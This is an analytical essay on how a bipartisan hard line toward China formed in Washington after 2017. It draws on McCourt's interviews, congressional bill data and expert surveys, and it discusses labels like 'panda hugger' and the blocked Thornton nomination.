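# Washington's bipartisan hard line on China and the cost of dissent, including over the AI race

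## How Washington's view of China hardened after 2017

Since about 2017, the leaders of both main US parties have treated China as the country's chief rival. For decades before that, Republican and Democratic presidents followed a policy called engagement. They built trade, diplomatic and social ties with China, expecting them to serve American interests and, by some accounts, to make China freer. Strategic competition, the policy that replaced engagement, treats China as a long-term rival that the United States must outcompete. People who favour a confrontational policy are called China hawks, a name many of them accept. "Dove", the word for someone who favours a less confrontational policy, is usually an insult in Washington.

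When both parties share a hard line on China, challenging some policy claims can be risky, whatever the evidence for them. One such claim may be that the United States must beat China in a race for decisive AI capability. The hard line is fairly recent, and several of the people who built it had spent years arguing unsuccessfully against an earlier consensus.

### What engagement was for

President Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972 to seek a partner against the Soviet Union, and the United States and China opened formal diplomatic relations in 1979. Hardly anyone called this "engagement" at the time. *Knowing the PRC*, by the sociologist David McCourt, quotes a former State Department official who rarely heard the word in the 1970s and 1980s and could recall no debate over "engagement" as such.

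The word "engagement" became useful after Chinese troops killed protesters at Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. Congress seemed ready to blacklist Beijing, and the old rationale for working with China, a common Soviet enemy, was disappearing. Washington went looking for a new one, as Davis (2025) recounts in *What Happened to "Engagement" with China?*. The new rationale was that trade and membership of international institutions would give China a stake in the existing order, open a vast market to American companies, and perhaps loosen the Communist Party's grip. Officials pressed this case hardest when seeking congressional support for China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which it joined in 2001. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, was still urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system.

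People still disagree about how much engagement rested on the hope of political change. McCourt (2022), in *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making*, accepts that leaders promised liberalization when selling the trade deal, but argues that everyday policy did not depend on it. Engagement plainly failed if the aim was a liberal China, but its record is mixed if the aim was a workable relationship and a growing market. On the economics, McCourt concludes that engagement succeeded too well, for only a fraction of Americans.

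In practice, engagement meant holding many meetings and withholding some criticism. Unofficial security dialogues in the Asia-Pacific grew from a handful in the early 1990s to 269 by 2008. Presidents avoided steps that might damage cooperation, such as labelling China a currency manipulator or hinting at a change in the US position on Taiwan. McCourt recounts that in late 2009 the heads of four large US multinationals asked Barack Obama to push back against Chinese trade discrimination. Timothy Geithner, the treasury secretary, thought the harm from Chinese practices was small compared with the risk of retaliation, and Obama resisted the calls for action.

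Dissent on China also had consequences before 2017, when the dissenters were hawks. They had a foothold in Washington. In 2000 Congress set up two commissions to watch China, one on human rights and one on the security implications of trade. At a hearing of the trade commission in 2007, the journalist James Mann warned that China might well be richer in 25 years and still an autocracy. The economist Peter Navarro, later Trump's trade adviser, testified the same day. But the hawks were outside the mainstream. A retired intelligence officer told McCourt that before 2012 the pro-engagement experts had mocked people like him as uneducated. When Defense Secretary Ashton Carter described China as a great power competitor in May 2016, the White House told the Pentagon to stop using the phrase, for fear that it would become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

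### From the 2017 strategy to the Select Committee

Donald Trump's administration formally broke with earlier China policy in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, published on 18 December 2017. The strategy argued that two decades of policy had assumed that engaging rivals and including them in global commerce would turn them into trustworthy partners: "For the most part, this premise turned out to be false." It classed China with Russia as a revisionist power, one seeking to change the international order in its own favour, and accused China of trying to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. But it also said that neither country's intentions were necessarily fixed and that competition need not mean hostility.

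Some of the warmest reviews came from outside Trump's camp. Four days later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with many ties to Democratic officials, praised the administration in *Trump's NSS takes a harder line on China* (2017) for "rightly recognizing" that China had failed to liberalize and had gamed international institutions. In a Texas National Security Review roundtable, Zach Cooper and Mira Rapp-Hooper applauded the end of the hope that China would become a "responsible stakeholder"; Rapp-Hooper later served under Joe Biden. Brookings' *Was pre-Trump U.S. policy towards China based on false premises?* agreed that China was challenging American power but called parts of the strategy's account of past policy "dubious analysis, and bad history".

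The National Defense Strategy followed in January 2018. It ranked long-term competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism as the Defense Department's main concern. The Pentagon had been moving in this direction since at least November 2014, when it announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep a technological edge over rivals of similar strength, above all China.

Two Democrats, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, then took up the case in "The China Reckoning", which *Foreign Affairs* published on 13 February 2018. Both were former diplomats who had taken part in engagement. As ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?* summarizes it, they argued that administrations of both parties had been too confident in America's power to change China. They said that economic liberalization had not brought political openness, that China had not accepted an American-led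 security order, and that Washington should stop expecting either. The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi, whose reply appears in the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?*, admired their self-criticism and thought their advice about realistic expectations was worth taking seriously.

One former State Department official told McCourt that Campbell and Ratner had exaggerated to position themselves for jobs in a future Democratic administration. The official was anonymous and was guessing at their motives. McCourt thinks they held the view sincerely and also found it useful, which seems about right.

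By May 2020, when the Trump administration sent Congress its *United States Strategic Approach to the People's Republic of China*, the two parties' experts were writing in much the same terms. McCourt calls the document strikingly similar to Campbell and Ratner's essay in a 2023 interview that accompanies his *Trump 2.0 Has Created New Bedfellows Among America’s China Watchers*. Biden then brought Campbell and Ratner into government, with Campbell in charge of Indo-Pacific affairs at the National Security Council. In May 2021 Campbell said that the era of engagement was over.

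Biden's officials talked more about allies and rebuilding industry at home, and they tried gentler labels such as "responsible" or "managed" competition, but they still treated the relationship as strategic competition. In the same interview, McCourt doubted that anyone would try to return to engagement, partly because of the sheer effort involved and partly because "you can't use the term engagement anymore". The strategic competition framing has since lasted through a second change of party, although the White House softened its tone towards Beijing in 2025.

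The harder line gained its own institution in Congress on 10 January 2023, when the House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to create a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the House Select Committee). *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Christopher Chivvis and Miller (2023), reports that every Republican who voted was in favour, along with 146 Democrats, and that all 65 votes against came from Democrats. Their stated worry was that the committee would become partisan, so their opposition should not be taken as a sign that they were doves on China.

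Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican with a doctorate and a military background, became the committee's chair, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois became its senior Democrat. The committee can investigate and recommend but has no legislative jurisdiction, so it exerts influence through hearings, publicity and bills that its staff draft for members to introduce. Many of its ten military recommendations in 2023, most of them about Taiwan, went into the House and Senate versions of the next defense bill. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credits the committee's scrutiny with putting Wall Street and Silicon Valley on notice over their investments in China.

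House Speaker Kevin McCarthy said of China, "We'll just need one philosophy, with one principle". The Diplomat's *The Pyrrhic Victory of a China Consensus* (2023) treated the remark as a warning sign. It argued that much of the anger in foreign policy debate now came from competition to be the most hawkish on China, and that a consensus is less likely to be right when it comes from fear.

### The hawks' explanation: China changed

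Most people in Washington would explain all this simply. China changed, so policy changed.

The hawks' case rests on a failed prediction. Engagement's supporters had forecast that a richer and better-connected China would grow more open at home and more cooperative abroad. China did get richer, but under Xi Jinping it also became more repressive, with mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, a high-tech surveillance state and the crushing of protest in Hong Kong. It built up what the White House in 2017 called the most capable and best-funded military after America's own, enlarged its nuclear arsenal and put military installations on artificial islands in the South China Sea. It subsidized its industries, forced foreign companies to hand over technology and stole what it could not get that way. It punished US allies economically when they displeased it. In the hawks' view, engagement had also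 helped to fund and equip a rival by giving China access to American markets, laboratories and universities.

Hawks disagree about the extent of the danger. Some worry mainly about lost factories and unfair trade. Gallagher, opening the Select Committee's first hearing in February 2023, described "an existential struggle over what life will look like in the 21st century". Senator Marco Rubio predicted a new dark age of conquest and totalitarianism if the United States failed to respond. Senator Tom Cotton wanted to cut economic ties to slow China's growth, with "total American victory" as the goal. Michael Pillsbury, a former Defense Department official who advised Trump, believed that China's leaders had been following a long-term plan to replace the United States as the leading superpower, which would mean that engagement could never have worked.

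One critic of engagement told McCourt that the seven islands China built in the South China Sea were "really what busted open the floodgate". The critic complained that administrations had pursued engagement for 40 years based on expert testimony from its supporters, and saw the islands as physical evidence against that testimony.

This explanation is strong because the events happened and gave very different people a reason to favor a harder line. A human rights advocate who was not a natural supporter of Trump told McCourt of being "thrilled" with Trump's China policy. Orville Schell, David Shambaugh, Winston Lord and other senior figures with long ties to engagement changed their minds about it. The explanation also accounts for why Biden kept Trump's China policy when he reversed so many of Trump's other policies.

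China's conduct explains the timing of the shift less well. No Chinese action in 2017 set it off. China had confronted the United States over Taiwan in 1996, and in April 2001 it held 24 American aviators after the Hainan Island incident, but neither crisis led to a rethink on this scale. For a new naval base or a stolen design to change policy, someone has to decide that it proves the whole approach was mistaken, and has to be in a position to act on that conclusion.

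### McCourt's explanation: new people

Between late 2016 and early 2022, McCourt interviewed 134 US-based China experts, scholars and former policymakers. He came to think that engagement with China ended largely because one group of people displaced another. He calls the two groups "engagers" and "anti-engagers" because he finds "hawk" and "dove" misleading. The split cut across party and ideology, with human rights campaigners and military planners on the same side.

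The process, as he tells it, had a political, a professional and a personal side. Politically, Trump's victory cut off White House access for people whom earlier administrations had routinely consulted, including the main business groups and the established think tanks, even conservative ones on which a Republican would normally draw. Many Republican-leaning security experts had already signed an open letter against Trump in March 2016. The people who came in had other backgrounds. Navarro and the trade lawyer Robert Lighthizer saw China as an economic predator. Matthew Pottinger, a former marine and *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Beijing, and Randall Schriver at the Pentagon saw mainly a military problem. Steve Bannon, Stephen Miller and Mike Pompeo saw a threat to liberal democracy itself. Chance played some part in the selection, as Navarro reportedly came to Trump's notice after Jared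 Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, searched the internet and found his book *Death by China*.

The two camps also disagreed about what counted as expertise on China. Engagers valued fluent Chinese, years in the country and personal contacts there, and they prided themselves on nuance. Their opponents saw those contacts as compromising and the nuance as a way of avoiding an obvious threat. Many of these opponents had made their careers in defence and intelligence, where they read Chinese military writing and classified reports. The engagers thought these newcomers were barely China experts. Once officials had made up their minds about China, they had much less use for specialists in its complexities.

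People who had spent decades building ties with China took the new hard line personally, as a judgment on their life's work. McCourt heard about one former business leader who stopped listening when the subject came up, apparently because it implied that he had wasted his career. Those who had long favored a harder line felt vindicated after years of ridicule.

The engagers then split among themselves. In February 2017, a task force of China experts published recommendations for the new administration that were firm on trade and security but still endorsed engagement. Twelve participants signed, including Campbell and Lord. Six others declined, among them Jeffrey Bader, who had been Obama's adviser on Asia, and J. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to China. By the time a second report appeared in 2019, some of the original members had dropped out. A prominent engager, joking to McCourt,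 compared those in the middle of the road to roadkill.

McCourt's interviews are good evidence of how it felt to work in this field as it changed, but weaker evidence of what caused the change. He started with well-known experts at Washington think tanks and followed their referrals, and many of the people he interviewed were involved in the dispute and were explaining their rivals' behaviour as well as their own. He has no count of how many experts changed their minds because of something China did. He also concedes that engagement would have been strained whoever had won in 2016, and that Hillary Clinton would probably have taken a tougher line too.

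The two explanations conflict less than McCourt sometimes suggests. China's conduct explains why there was a strong case for a tougher policy. Turnover explains why the people making that case got the offices in 2017, why they discarded the whole framework when they could have adjusted parts of it, and why their opponents lost standing as well as the argument. The explanations do conflict in their extreme forms, but the record fits neither the claim that any administration facing the same China would have done the same thing at the same time nor the claim that China's behaviour was just material for a fight over jobs.

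McCourt worries that Washington will ignore critics of the new strategy because of who they are, whatever they argue. This concern matters more for the cost of dissent, because an expert can correct a factual error and carry on, but cannot recover as easily once their credentials are themselves grounds for suspicion.

### Congress as a test

Trump's appointments alone don't explain the shift, because members of Congress also took a harder line. In *Why Polarization Won't Stop Washington's New Bipartisan Consensus on China*, Carothers and Sun tracked 638 China-related bills introduced between 2013 and 2023. They counted a bill as bipartisan if at least 10 percent of each party's legislators backed it in at least one chamber. That threshold is low, but nearly all the bills that met it also had the support of at least 25 percent of each party.

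The number of such bills jumped starting in 2019, and their content changed too. An earlier House resolution on Tibet "encourages" dialogue and "raises concerns", whereas the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of 2020 imposes sanctions on people responsible for abuses. The shift ran across trade, technology, human rights, military affairs and public health, while the parties could agree on little else. By contrast, after Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, no bill demanding substantive action on Iran alone won even 10 percent support from both parties. Carothers and Sun infer that a foreign threat overcomes polarization when legislators think it endangers American predominance as well as security.

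Carothers and Sun read 3,860 tweets about China by 63 senators to find out what had motivated the legislators. The tweets were overwhelmingly negative and became much more frequent from about 2018. Senators cited intellectual property theft, Chinese progress in 5G networks, the camps in Xinjiang, pressure on US allies, and China's first overseas naval base, all of which had happened or come to light in 2017 and 2018. Carothers and Sun conclude that these events drove the consensus more than Trump did. Democrats who fought him on nearly everything else joined it, and he had shown little interest in human rights.

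This is the best support there is for the view that China changed, and it limits how much the turnover McCourt describes can explain, but it is not conclusive. One development on the senators' list is the trade war, which the Trump administration itself launched in July 2018. The surge in bills also came more than a year after the National Security Strategy, so it would fit the explanation that the new officials' view of China spread to Capitol Hill about as well as the explanation that senators were responding to news from China. Tweets are also public statements, so they show what senators wanted voters to hear.

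Chivvis and Miller, who interviewed congressional staff from both parties, found moderates on China "on the back foot", worried that voters would mistake restraint for weakness or a lack of patriotism. Some senators still dissented openly. In 2022, when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee debated a bill to upgrade relations with Taiwan and threaten China with automatic sanctions, senators from both parties called it needlessly provocative. The committee approved the bill 17 to 5, and a revised version became law as part of that year's defense bill.

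Republicans also attacked Biden as "soft on China", and Carothers and Sun expect such accusations to push both parties towards tougher positions. Although the parties agree about the threat, they compete over who takes it more seriously, so neither has much to gain from sounding mild. Many Democrats in Congress had still not set out a full position on China by late 2023. Chivvis and Miller could not tell whether these members had yet to form one or feared the consequences of taking a moderate one.

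## How far Washington agreed about China

Members of Congress increasingly voted together on China, but legislators can back the same bill for different reasons and disagree about what should follow it. The consequences of dissent depend partly on how much Washington really agreed. If nearly everyone who worked on China held the same view, few people had a different one to hide, but if opinion was divided, the appearance of agreement needs explaining.

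In *Washington has succumbed to dangerous groupthink on China*, the journalist Fareed Zakaria wrote that watching the House Select Committee's first hearing, in February 2023, was like going back to the 1950s. Members of both parties competed to denounce China and blamed its Communist Party for drug use, covid-19 and even unemployment, which was then at its lowest in more than 50 years. Zakaria called the consensus "a classic example of groupthink" and thought it came above all from fear of looking soft. He too regarded China as the most serious great-power challenger in decades, and he wanted a more considered policy for that reason.

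The columnist Max Boot made a complaint like Zakaria's in March 2023, recalling Congress's bipartisan vote for war with Iraq. The Washington Examiner's *What Max Boot gets wrong about China alarmism* (2023) replied that Boot had supported that war himself, and that the parties were cooperating on China because the threat was growing starker. A unanimous hearing can't settle this argument, because it would look the same whether the evidence had persuaded every member or every member was afraid to object.

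In The National Interest's *Washington is Suffering from Policy Capture, Not Groupthink, on China*, McCourt argued that critics of engagement had risen to office, leaving people who wanted to manage the competition carefully "at most, politely tolerated". He called this "policy capture" and thought "groupthink" was the wrong word. The psychologist Irving Janis had used "groupthink" for small decision-making groups whose members keep quiet to hold the group together. McCourt said Washington's China experts feel no need to do this and argue all the time.

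The two labels call for different remedies. A group that has drifted into agreement can appoint a devil's advocate or a "red team" to attack its assumptions. That won't sway officials who are deliberately pushing for a harder line, so McCourt wanted the administration to listen to the people it had sidelined.

"Policy capture" fits the turnover of 2017 better than "groupthink" does, but it is a loaded name for something fairly ordinary. Every administration hires people who share its outlook, and supporters of engagement had held the same posts for decades. To justify the term, McCourt would need to show that officials dismissed good arguments because of who made them, and his short essay offers little evidence of that. He describes dissenters who speak up and lose, so his account also hardly covers the politicians Zakaria describes, who are too worried about looking soft to dissent at all.

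### Agreement on the problem, disagreement on the answer

In Brookings' *Questioning the presumption of a US “consensus” on China policy*, published in July 2024, the foreign policy analysts Ali Wyne and Ryan Hass noted that both parties saw China as the United States' foremost competitor. Beyond that, they found "vigorous debates" about how dangerous China was, whether earlier policy had been a mistake and what the new policy should achieve.

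On trade, some people wanted to revoke China's normal trading status and separate the two economies. Others wanted only to depend less on China for vital goods, and disagreed about how far to go. On Taiwan, some wanted an explicit promise to defend the island against a Chinese attack in any circumstances. Others preferred the existing policy of discouraging both Beijing and Taipei from upsetting the peace. Wyne and Hass thought the Taiwan dispute alone should largely discredit the idea of a consensus, since it concerned how to avoid a catastrophic war. They added that these debates were easier to see in Congress and among outside experts than inside the executive branch, as one would roughly expect from McCourt's account.

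Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, rejected the charge of groupthink in an interview with The Wire China in late 2024. He saw "a consensus of concern" about China but no agreement on what to do. Washington had spent four years arguing over whether to restrict American investment in China. The Biosecure Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, had just failed. The government had tried to shut Huawei out of 5G networks while letting it flourish in other businesses, and had not sanctioned Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras.

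Sayers's list is compatible with the rise in bipartisan bills that Carothers and Sun recorded. The vast majority of the China bills they tracked never became law. Most bills on any subject fail, so this doesn't indicate deadlock over China in particular. But the number of bills is a better measure of how many legislators wanted to act on China than of whether they agreed on what to do.

Pottinger and Gallagher made the disagreement over aims public in 2024, when they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States had to win its competition with China rather than manage it. Zakaria called this approach a big mistake. They replied in The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024) that he had described the risks of countering China without accounting for the consequences of failing to. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China under Biden, also disagreed with them, even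 though his book *The Long Game* argued that China had a strategy to displace the American-led order. ChinaTalk's *What’s the Endgame for US-China?* reports his view that efforts to manage the competition made the United States more competitive, because they reassured allies and the American public that it was acting responsibly.

Washington did not agree on what winning against China would involve. In *The Case Against the China Consensus* (2024), Weiss complained that Washington was pursuing an open-ended competition without defining success. Wyne, writing for the Lowy Institute in December 2025, still found no agreement on what victory would mean in practice.

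Washington mostly agreed about the threat from China and disagreed only about how to respond, but claims about the threat varied widely in strength. Nearly everyone accepted that China was a major competitor. Gallagher's claim of an "existential struggle" went much further, and accepting it rules out most of the milder responses. No member or witness at the hearing challenged him.

The National Interest's *Deconstructing the Bipartisan Consensus on the China Threat* compares Gallagher's language with the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published about a week later. Gallagher had described a Communist Party set on a world full of totalitarian states. The agencies expected China to seek to be the leading power in East Asia and "a major power on the world stage", and thought its leaders would try to reduce tensions with Washington when that suited them. The essay describes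 China as a ruthless opponent but argues that the agencies would have reported a plan for global domination if they had evidence of one. That argument relies heavily on what a single public document leaves out. Still, the committee's leaders were plainly making stronger claims than the government's own analysts.

### McCourt's four camps

McCourt sorted America's China experts into four camps. He calls them "ideal types", meaning simplified portraits that real people fit only roughly.

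The Strategic Competitors held the centre of the debate under both Trump and Biden. They were mostly early or mid-career, moved between government and Washington think tanks, and had little personal or professional stake in China. They wanted to turn long-term competition into a working policy. McCourt describes Pottinger as central to this group, alongside Democrats such as Campbell, Ratner and Doshi.

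The New Cold Warriors shared much of this analysis but put it in darker terms. They saw China as a rival or outright enemy, and the Cold War as a real precedent for a global struggle. Biden's talk of "responsible competition" alarmed them. The group included Navarro and Bannon, some human rights advocates, and several retired military and intelligence officers. Most worked at some distance from the executive branch and were closer to Congress and public opinion. McCourt thinks this freed them to take harder positions, since they did not have to manage relations with China.

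The Engagers, many of them former diplomats or organizers of exchanges, defended the old policy's record. Roy, the former ambassador, thought it absurd to say engagement had failed, since it had never been one strategy with uniform goals. Engagers agreed that China had not developed as Americans hoped, but they asked what Washington should have done differently. They made their case in an open letter to the *Washington Post* in July 2019. RAND's *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (2019) noted that many signers were sharp and persistent critics of Chinese conduct.

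The Competitive Coexisters were mostly younger than the Engagers and had no old policy to defend. They accepted that the United States and China would compete, but found "competition" too vague to guide policy and looked for ways the two countries could cooperate while competing. They worried that talk of a new Cold War would encourage hostility towards Asian Americans. When others argued for spending on childcare or infrastructure to compete with China, many Coexisters replied that the United States should fund them anyway.

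Human rights and Taiwan divided the camps most clearly. Before Beijing hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics, New Cold Warriors wanted to move the Games or reconsider American participation, while Engagers and Coexisters did not want human rights to dominate the relationship. Biden chose a diplomatic boycott, which kept officials at home and let athletes compete. On Taiwan, Engagers defended "strategic ambiguity", the long-standing practice of not saying whether the United States would fight for the island. Strategic Competitors and New Cold Warriors wanted Washington to make its intentions clear.

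McCourt doesn't count how many experts belong to each camp, so we can't tell from his account whether the Coexisters were a tenth of the field or a third. The boundaries between camps are also unclear. He places Schriver's think tank near the Strategic Competitors and later calls Schriver himself a New Cold Warrior. Pottinger and Doshi, whom he had put in the same camp, disagreed in 2024 about whether to try to win. McCourt had already identified the weakness behind that disagreement. He thought the Strategic Competitors were at their best when describing the challenge from China and at their worst when explaining what competing with it meant.

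### Measuring the disagreement

In *The Elusive Consensus* (2026), the political scientists Alex Yu-Ting Lin and Robert Ralston tested whether Americans agreed even about the threat. In December 2022 they ran parallel surveys of 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts were 255 policymakers, 231 think tank researchers and 789 academics at US universities who work on international relations. (These figures add up to 1,275, but the small discrepancy does not affect the results.) The policymakers had worked on national security, trade or development under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump in his first term.

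Respondents rated on a scale from 0 to 6 how much the Belt and Road Initiative threatened the US national interest. China launched the initiative in 2013 to build railways, ports, pipelines and other infrastructure around the world. Lin and Ralston chose it because it bears on trade, security and international institutions. Ratner, for instance, had warned that the initiative could give China military access overseas.

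The policymakers scored 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other groups, whose averages were much closer to the neutral midpoint. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in all four groups. The party gap was widest among policymakers, the people who are supposed to have formed the bipartisan consensus, at 1.05 points, compared with 0.28 points among the public.

Experts also differed by field. Compared with other experts, security specialists were more worried, by around half a point in the think tanks, and East Asia specialists were less worried, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Lin and Ralston put this down to training. Security specialists tend to see China in terms of great-power rivalry and past European wars, while regional specialists pay more attention to local context. People who already worry about foreign threats may also be more likely to go into security work. Lin and Ralston don't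 assume the regional specialists are right, and warn that these specialists can get too close to the detail of Chinese politics to see its strategic effects.

Lin and Ralston also ran an experiment on whether China could reassure Americans. Every respondent read that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had called concerns about the initiative in Africa overstated. A control group read nothing more. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to read one of three justifications:

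- China was waiving and restructuring African countries' debts. Political scientists call this a "costly signal", because a country with aggressive aims would be less willing to pay for it.
- The initiative would bring growth that benefited everyone, including the United States if it chose to take part.
- China was only doing what the United States did in Africa, so it was unfair to criticize it.

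The message about debt relief lowered the perceived threat from China by 0.50 points among think tank researchers. The promise of mutual gains lowered it by about 0.53 points among Republican, security and East Asia experts, who might otherwise disagree about China. The appeal to fairness raised it by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public. Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who do not see China as an equal may hear a demand for equal treatment as a challenge to US primacy. None of the messages reassured the policymakers.

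The think tank result encourages Lin and Ralston. Neil Ketchley and colleagues had found that American think tank reports on the initiative in the Middle East and North Africa presented it as a threat to US interests, although its real impact there was modest, and they suspected an echo chamber. Lin and Ralston reason that if think tank researchers worry less after reading about debt relief, new information can still change their views.

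The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. If the samples were divided evenly among the four versions, each version went to fewer than 60 people in the think tank sample and about 64 policymakers. Groups that small can easily miss a real effect, so the results do not establish that nothing China did could reassure policymakers. With three messages and many subgroups to compare, a few differences could also appear by chance. The gaps in overall threat perception do not depend on these small groups.

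But those gaps concern one Chinese programme at one moment. Someone could regard China as a dangerous rival and still think the Belt and Road Initiative was a poor investment, and members of the public who had barely heard of it may have picked the middle of the scale. The survey also came shortly before a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, after which the House voted 419 to 0 to condemn China, as Greve and Gambino reported in the *Guardian*. The policymakers had all served in past administrations, none in Biden's. Some had worked for presidents who practised engagement, yet as a group they were the most worried. Working in government may itself make people more wary of China, apart from any effect of Trump's 2017 appointments.

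Lin and Ralston conclude that the consensus "has always been overstated". Their data support this if consensus means that different groups felt equally threatened. The data provide much less evidence about the weaker claim that most groups saw China as some kind of rival. Michael Cerny and Rory Truex, who asked foreign policy professionals about a broader range of China questions, also found wide differences of opinion.

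### The parties and the public

The party gap is some evidence against Carothers and Sun's theory that a challenge to American predominance brings the parties together. A researcher writing for Good Authority traced American responses to 71 foreign security crises since the early twentieth century and found little evidence that such threats consistently reduced polarization. When the country was already divided, the parties usually disagreed about the new threat too. Both findings can be true, since legislators may pass bills together while their voters grow further apart.

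Democratic and Republican voters have moved far apart on China. In the July 2025 survey behind the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), 66 percent of Democrats but 33 percent of Republicans preferred friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power. This was the widest gap since the question first appeared in 2006. In a poll that Michigan Public (2026) reported in May 2026, three-quarters of Republicans favoured higher tariffs on Chinese goods and 83 percent of Democrats opposed them.

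Some of this is probably a reaction to Trump, as the Chicago Council's analysis suggests. Democrats may have accepted competition with China more readily when a Democrat was running it. About eight in ten people in each party still opposed letting China dominate Asia, and majorities in both thought it very important to avoid a war and to keep America's technological edge. These polls are of ordinary Americans, though, most of whom risk nothing at work by giving a mild opinion of China.

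### Appeals to consensus

Even a shallow consensus can narrow a debate if people appeal to it. Weiss noticed that defenders of Biden's China policy answered critics by saying it matched a broad consensus about the challenge and the steps needed to meet it. That reply doesn't show whether the steps will work. Wyne and Hass warned that Washington was closing off options to stay within a "thin, brittle" consensus. Lin and Ralston thought the need to compete had become a truism, which made it too easy to skip questions about the competition's purpose and cost.

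None of them names a policy that officials abandoned for this reason, and the 2024 quarrel over victory took place in the country's most prominent foreign policy journal. But that quarrel was mainly about how to compete. Anyone who doubted that China should be treated as America's chief rival had to dispute the one point on which leaders of both parties agreed.

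## "Panda hugger" and other labels, and the penalties behind them

Long before 2017, Washington called people with a mild view of China "panda huggers", meaning that they seemed too friendly to its government. The term plays on "tree-hugger". The earliest example in Word Spy's entry *panda-hugger* is from a February 2000 *Washington Post* article by Robert Kaiser and Steven Mufson.

The article was about the Blue Team, a loose alliance of congressional aides, conservative journalists, Taiwan lobbyists, former intelligence officers and a few academics who saw a rising China as a danger. William Triplett, a Senate aide who had once analysed China for the CIA, took the name from Chinese war games, in which blue forces fight red ones. The alliance called its rivals the "Red Team", and its friends also called them "panda-huggers" and "the Relationship Police". In *China Concerns*, Podobnik (2000)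 forwarded the article to a mailing list of left-wing scholars. He worried that progressives had so many complaints of their own about China's record on labour and human rights that they would not resist the Blue Team's campaign.

Other people soon picked up the nickname. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, Time described the Republican Party as split between "China-bashers" and pro-business "panda-huggers". In January 2006 Robert Zoellick, the official who had urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder", posed for a photograph in Chengdu holding a baby panda. This horrified Washington's China sceptics, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Revenge of the Panda Hugger* (2006). The same article described Zoellick pressing Beijing over its support for African dictators, so the photograph was a poor guide to his policy. In 2022 China's ambassador, Qin Gang, joked that giant pandas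 were no longer endangered but panda huggers were, as Delaney reported in *Panda diplomacy, 50 years on*. Shi pointed out in *China sends pandas abroad as envoys of goodwill but locks out ‘panda-huggers’* that Beijing had itself pressured foreign China scholars, which often backfired with the moderates.

Critics were also using harsher words by then. The New Republic's *Beijing Bull* described congressional Republicans accusing Bill Clinton of "high treason" on China's behalf, and a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000 attacked his administration's "record of appeasement".

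### Naive, soft or compromised

"Panda hugger" can mean that someone is wrong about China, afraid of it or working for it. More recent insults are more specific. The Wire China reported in late 2024 that people in Washington increasingly dismissed doves as "naive, or worse, compromised".

If an analyst argues that a new tariff would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, a critic who calls the analyst naive shifts the discussion from the tariff to the analyst's judgement. That can be fair, because people who have misread China before may do it again. James Fanell, a retired navy intelligence officer, used this reasoning in a July 2019 open letter to Donald Trump. He complained that experts of the "China-engagement school" had promised "time and again" that a richer China would become a responsible stakeholder (Taipei Times, 2019). But a bad forecast about Chinese politics is weak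 evidence about the effects of a tariff, and it counts only against the people who made it.

Calling analysts "soft on China" accuses them of weakness, though they may prefer a milder policy because they think it would leave the United States stronger. The label turns the choice into a test of nerve, so the tougher option wins whatever its results. Comparisons with the 1930s have the same effect. *In Search of an Enemy*, by the trade journalist Rushford (2002), says the Blue Team regarded China watchers who rejected its line as "Neville Chamberlains", after the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler.

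Calling someone "compromised" or "in Beijing's pocket" is the most damaging accusation, because it gives listeners a reason to ignore even accurate evidence. A denial doesn't help much, since a compromised person would deny it too. China specialists are especially vulnerable to the accusation, because they learn about the country partly through trips and contacts that make people suspicious.

Rushford gives a small example from 2002, when William Reinsch was the only member of a congressional commission on China to dissent from its report. He thought it ironic that the report criticized the Chinese for seeing America as a hegemon while itself taking a hegemonic view of American interests in Asia. The columnist Frank Gaffney, a prominent Blue Team member, identified him only as a member of "the China lobby". Reinsch did run a trade association whose corporate members wanted business with China,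 and Gaffney's readers had good reason to want to know that, but they also needed to know his objection.

An insult matters more when someone with power acts on it. The best-documented cases of this concern China policy in general, and AI was not the central issue in any of them.

### Blocking an appointment

Susan Thornton, a diplomat for more than 25 years who spoke Mandarin and Russian, became the State Department's acting head of East Asian affairs soon after Trump took office. In 2017 Steve Bannon, then the White House chief strategist, told an interviewer, "I'm getting Susan Thornton out at State", according to The Diplomat (2017), but he left the White House while she was still in the job. That December Trump, backed by Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, nominated Thornton to hold the job permanently, which required Senate confirmation.

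Senator Marco Rubio led the opposition. He accused her of undermining Taiwan, downplaying human rights abuses in China and putting smooth relations with Beijing ahead of reciprocity. He also doubted her candour about an incident in May 2017, when four Chinese security officials went to New York to press Guo Wengui, an exiled billionaire, to return to China. Their visas did not allow the trip. The FBI wanted to arrest them, but State Department officials blocked the arrests.

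At her hearing in February 2018, Thornton said she did not recall taking part in the decision and that she had known about the discussions but "did not weigh in". In April she wrote that she had been abroad during the crucial conference call and that one of her deputies had joined it. Gertz, in *Controversial State Department Nominee In Trouble*, called her answers conflicting. They do read as evasive, but an official can know about a decision without helping to make it. Rubio had a stronger case on another point. Thornton described keeping Taiwan's flag off department websites as long-standing policy, yet she acknowledged that guidelines from 2011 had allowed the flag and that the rule had changed under her direction in 2015.

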